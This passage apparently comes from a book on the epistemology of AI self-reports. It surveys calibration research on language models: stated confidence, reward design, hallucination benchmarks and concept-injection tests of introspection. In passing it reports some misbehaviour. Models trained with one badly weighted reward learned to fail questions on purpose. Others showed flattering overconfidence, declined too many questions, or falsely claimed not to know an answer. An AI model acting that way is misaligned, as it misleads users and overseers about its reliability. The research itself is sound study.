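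Suppose that when people online answer questions about old films, 60% of them add "I am 90% sure" and 40% add "I am 70% sure", and that both groups are right 65% of the time. A model that gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4 after "I am" is perfectly calibrated about the text. But when it writes "I am 90% sure" after its own answer, it is repeating the writers' overconfidence. Its own answers might be right 30% or 99% of the time, and the loss does not measure how well the figure it writes matches that accuracy.

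So pre-training may have selected the word probabilities for accuracy and the sentence for its resemblance to what people write. Even if the people online had been perfectly calibrated, the figures would have been accurate about those people's knowledge of old films, not the model's.

Fine-tuning can change both. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, expressions of confidence will persist because they please raters. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this phase of training, at its simplest, as teaching models "to tell people what they want to hear". Such expressions would have a social function, like the confidence of a child whose parents praise him for sounding decisive. The word probabilities also lose some of their support from history, because training now makes a word more probable if it helps earn a reward, regardless of how often it would come next in ordinary text. We have to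 measure the results to find out how well calibrated they are.

A developer could also reward the accuracy of the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model gives a probability that each of its answers is correct, someone looks up the correct answer, and the reward depends on the squared error between that probability and the result (1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong). "I am 90% sure" would then persist where the answers it accompanied were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy would explain why the model states the probability, so the stated probability could have accuracy as its selected-effect function, and Graham's argument from function to reliability would apply. The function's normal conditions would be questions like those in training, which somebody already knew how to answer.

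## How accurate AI systems are about their own reliability

If an AI system's self-assessments are reliable because of what training rewarded, they should be accurate where training rewarded accuracy, but only in conditions like those of training. Researchers can test this prediction much more easily than a claim about our ancestors, because they can choose the reward, train a model and then change the questions.

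### Measuring calibration error

Most tests report the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
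|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 |

ECE = (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.12.

The chatbot's average confidence is 76% and it is right 68% of the time, a difference of 8 points. The ECE is higher because the underconfidence in the last row doesn't cancel the overconfidence in the first.

The ECE doesn't measure discrimination, since a chatbot that wrote "68%" after every answer would get a perfect score of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which does measure discrimination and was 0.75 for the woman's 100 recollections. Bins also differ between studies, so ECE figures are easiest to compare within one study.

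### Forecasts about trivia and other tasks

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports early tests by the AI company Anthropic, in which models answered multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities that the largest model assigned to the letters closely matched how often each option was right. A selectionist would expect this, since pre-training rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, and here one token was the whole answer. But accuracy and calibration both became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

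They also trained models to forecast whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the model learned to forecast about 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were very well calibrated. On other tasks, its forecasts were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. The table below gives the AUROC and then the average squared error. A lower error is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

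| Task | Forecasts trained on trivia only | Forecasts trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86; 0.15 | 0.87; 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93; 0.19 | 0.99; 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61; 0.43 | 0.85; 0.11 |
| Writing Python code | 0.69; 0.16 | 0.88; 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62; 0.20 | 0.75; 0.12 |

This is roughly what the selectionist predicts. The forecasts that had learned only from trivia were worse than useless as probabilities for story completion, and training on story completion fixed that. But the word "only" in the prediction is too strong. The trivia forecasts separated right from wrong answers in arithmetic very well. The forecasts for school maths problems also improved when the training became more varied, although neither version had trained on them. (They did go from mostly too low to too high.)

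Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the forecasts reflected only how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at forecasting its own success than the other's, so the forecasts depended at least partly on the particular model.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice medical exam questions were much more accurate than those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right 55% of the time. OpenAI had pre-trained both models to predict text, so the pre-training reward alone can't explain the difference.

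### Calibration before and after post-training

A model that answers in its own words can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of a single token doesn't measure its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%.

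Pre-training never scores this kind of confidence directly, but they argue that it should still produce calibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in this sense. It could lower its loss by making its most probable answer a little less probable on all such questions, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But to make this one, the network needs, before it writes the first word, some information about which answer it is likely to give.

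The theory therefore predicts good calibration in pre-trained models that answer immediately. It doesn't predict good calibration after training with other kinds of reward, or when a model reasons step by step and its final answer depends on the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and the results mostly agreed with the theory. Nearly all the pre-trained models that answered immediately were well calibrated, even the small ones, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

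A comparison of three versions of one model comes close to a controlled test of the selectionist prediction. The first version was only pre-trained. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, which still rewards accurate word probabilities. The third was then trained on preferences between answers, which does not reward that accuracy. Only the third was badly miscalibrated.

Their results with step-by-step reasoning show that a suitable reward is not enough to make a model's confidence accurate. Pre-trained models that reasoned before answering maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the 50 answers. These models had trained on the same loss as those that answered at once, but when they started reasoning they lacked the information needed to correct their confidence.

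Nakkiran and colleagues call the calibration a by-product of training, but it may still have a selected-effect function. Miscalibration of this kind raises the loss, so good calibration helps explain why the weights that produce it persist. The calibration isn't a self-report, because somebody has to draw 50 answers and count them to measure it. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only one answer.

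Post-training may also distort a model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests.

### Paying for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a right-or-wrong reward that encourages guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) treats overconfidence as a structural consequence of that reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the evidence that reinforcement learning tends to worsen calibration. They tried rewarding accurate self-reports directly.

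Damani and colleagues had the model write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. The reward was

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − 1 if right, q − 0 if wrong)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by setting q equal to p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

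The reward needs its first term because a model rewarded only for a small squared error could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that deliberately wrong answers can still score better if the squared error counts for more than the right answer. For example, if it counts double, a model that tries to answer correctly, has probability p of succeeding and reports that probability as its confidence scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the model would score better by failing on purpose and getting 0. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards sometimes learned to do this. On those questions, the models' self-assessments could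 be perfectly accurate, and selected for accuracy, even though their answers were useless.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions.

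| Model | Right, familiar | ECE, familiar | Right, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for calibration too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had an AUROC of 0.50 on both kinds of question. Its ECE was nearly equal to the share of its answers that were wrong, as we would expect if it reported full confidence every time. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward affected calibration far more than the instruction did.

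On unfamiliar questions, the new reward roughly halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The selectionist account requires only that conditions resemble those of training in ways that matter, so a partial improvement doesn't refute it. But nobody specified in advance how similar the six sets were to the training conditions, and the selectionist can't use the result to decide how similar they were.

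### Discrimination travels better than calibration

The calibration error in this experiment was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but discrimination hardly changed (AUROC 0.68 and 0.69, respectively). *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar pattern with a reward based only on squared error. Training on trivia reduced the ECE for trivia from 0.42 to 0.16, but the ECE for school maths problems barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33. The AUROC rose on both, from 0.52 to 0.83 on trivia and from 0.54 to 0.67 on maths.

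This makes sense if the model learns cues that are associated with error in many places, such as obscure names or conflicting evidence, along with a scale for converting them into percentages. The cues may still sort good answers from bad ones on a new task, but the scale depends on how often the model was right on the old one. A forager whose general confidence is inflated can have the same pattern, with doubts that still fall on the right memories. (All the question sets in these two experiments are in English, so they can't show whether either skill would survive a change of language.)

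Rewarding a model for accurate confidence doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence will be accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), another follow-up, tried a reward like Damani and colleagues' on a different model. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while the share of right answers varied between 69% and 81% from one stretch of training to another. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, so they claim only that calibration didn't come easily. One possible explanation is that a reward can favour lower confidence figures only if the model sometimes writes them, just as natural selection can favour only traits that occur in a population.

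*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward almost never stated very low confidence on a set of maths problems and remained overconfident overall. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that use tools such as search, and finds that better calibration carries over to noisy search results. Its reward scores every right answer above every wrong one, whereas under the original reward a right answer with 0% confidence scores no higher than a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

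### Commercial models on hard questions

Results from commercial models are harder to connect with the selectionist prediction, because companies usually don't publish what their training rewarded. These results still show how far users can rely on the models' confidence.

In late 2025, *AA-Omniscience* tested models on difficult factual questions and let them decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" below covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those to which it gave a wrong answer. The other columns are calculated from the first two.

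| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its answers were correct about as often as GPT-5's. It declined to answer much more often, which is sensible for a model that can answer fewer questions correctly. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that a model can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

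In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama gave wrong answers to 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave wrong answers to 58.7% and hardly ever declined. Llama therefore avoided many errors without giving fewer right answers than Gemma. Models can also decline too often, as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when each declined about half of the questions.

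Models' self-assessment improves only unevenly as their other abilities improve. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence by squared error. Larger models and more reasoning generally produced better scores, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester.

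A good estimate is also of little use if the system doesn't act on it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models questions that nobody could answer in advance, about short-term prices, sports fixtures and rain. Some models always committed to a prediction and others never did, and this had little to do with how capable they were. A single instruction made their actions match their estimates again. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but claimed not to know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?"

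*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models become less confident as their evidence gets worse. It gave them several kinds of input at once and made more and more of the inputs conflict. Every model abstained more often as the conflict grew, but still too rarely when the evidence had become hopelessly contradictory. At that point, people declined to answer about 98% of the time, while no model did so more than 82% of the time and two did so less than a quarter of the time.

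### One hundred open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested self-assessment on problems far longer and harder than trivia questions. In August 2026, they requested a list of 100 unsolved conjectures from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. All of them had to come from geometric analysis, and the model had to give itself at least an even chance of settling each one within one or two sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. They verified the solutions with the proof-checking software Lean, though some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts without proof.

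| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's confidence estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51, and answering 50% every time would have given a lower squared error. The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try first, because they tended to be higher for the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of one problem to another for a full proof.

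The request may have made the overconfidence worse. The model had to list 100 problems it could probably solve, and if there were fewer than 100, it could comply only by inflating its figures. The AUROC is also a rough estimate, because there were only 9 successes, some of them on closely related problems. Still, nobody could have rewarded accurate forecasts about these conjectures in training, since nobody knew the answers. The result therefore fits the selectionist prediction about calibration, but that prediction does not explain why the ranking remained informative.

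### Detecting a planted concept

All of these tests compare a model's confidence with facts about its answers. A model could do well on them by learning which topics are hard, without any access to its internal workings.

There is evidence that models contain information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated pattern in a network's internal activity that varies with whether its answer is right. It also found a pattern that controls the confidence the model states. The two were almost unrelated (as directions in the space of possible activity, they were nearly at right angles). So a model may have a kind of internal monitor, but its statement "I am 90% sure" does not come from that monitor. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* suggests that training can connect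 the internal estimate to the stated one. When its researchers trained a model to state the estimate they had read from its internal activity, its expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions fell to 0.03.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced a more direct test by Jack Lindsey. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey first found the pattern of activity that goes with a known concept, such as text in capital letters. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the pattern on only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Some models immediately reported an injection and named the concept. The timing matters because a model that had already written about capital letters could have inferred the answer from its own text.

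The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected about 20% of injections, with a false-alarm rate of about 0%, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In the experiment, a report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence against one. If half the trials had injections, a trial with no report would still have a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%, chance of containing one. Lindsey also warns that colourful details in the reports, such as a thought being "overly intense", may be embellishments.

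Other researchers have found the effect in models whose weights are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the probabilities a model gave to possible replies carried information about an injection even when its written reply denied it. But the paper also describes work by critics finding that models can't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the text they are reading. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual without detecting that the change is in their own activity. That would still require some sensitivity to an internal change, but a much less specific kind than the reports claim.

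Lindsey told the news site Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that the ability "emerged without training". If so, it doesn't fit the prediction that self-reports are accurate only where training rewarded accuracy. A selectionist can call the ability a by-product and deny that the reports have warrant, but that leaves their accuracy unexplained. Later work by Rivera and Africa, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, fits the prediction better. They trained models specifically to detect injections. The best detection rate was 95.5%, with no false alarms, and the models correctly named 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in training.

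### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a chatbot writes "I am 70% sure" after its answers about old films because people online often use that phrase, and 70% of those answers happen to be right. Assuming the chatbot has beliefs, could such a self-report be warranted?

A simple reliabilist can say yes, if the match is stable across the stated conditions and isn't a coincidence in one batch of questions. On Graham's account, the answer is no, because the accuracy of the figure doesn't explain why the chatbot writes it. The two views disagree in the same way about Sam's brain lesion. Graham's answer could change if the developers test the figures, find them accurate and keep the habit for that reason, because the habit then starts to acquire the right sort of history. An internalist who grounds warrant in conscious feelings would first ask whether the chatbot has any.

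A self-report can also rest on an unexpected cue without being right for the wrong reason in the selectionist's sense. Rivera and Africa's models may detect an injection only because something seems unusual. But if training kept the response to that cue because it produced correct reports, then responding to it is how the process normally works. The woman likewise relies on how easily the name "Martin" comes to her, rather than detecting directly that it is true. The cue becomes a problem where unusual text is as common as injections, because it would then produce false reports.

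If a user has checked enough of the chatbot's film answers, and her next question is of the same kind, she has good reason to treat "70% sure" as 70%. She doesn't need to know what made the chatbot write it.
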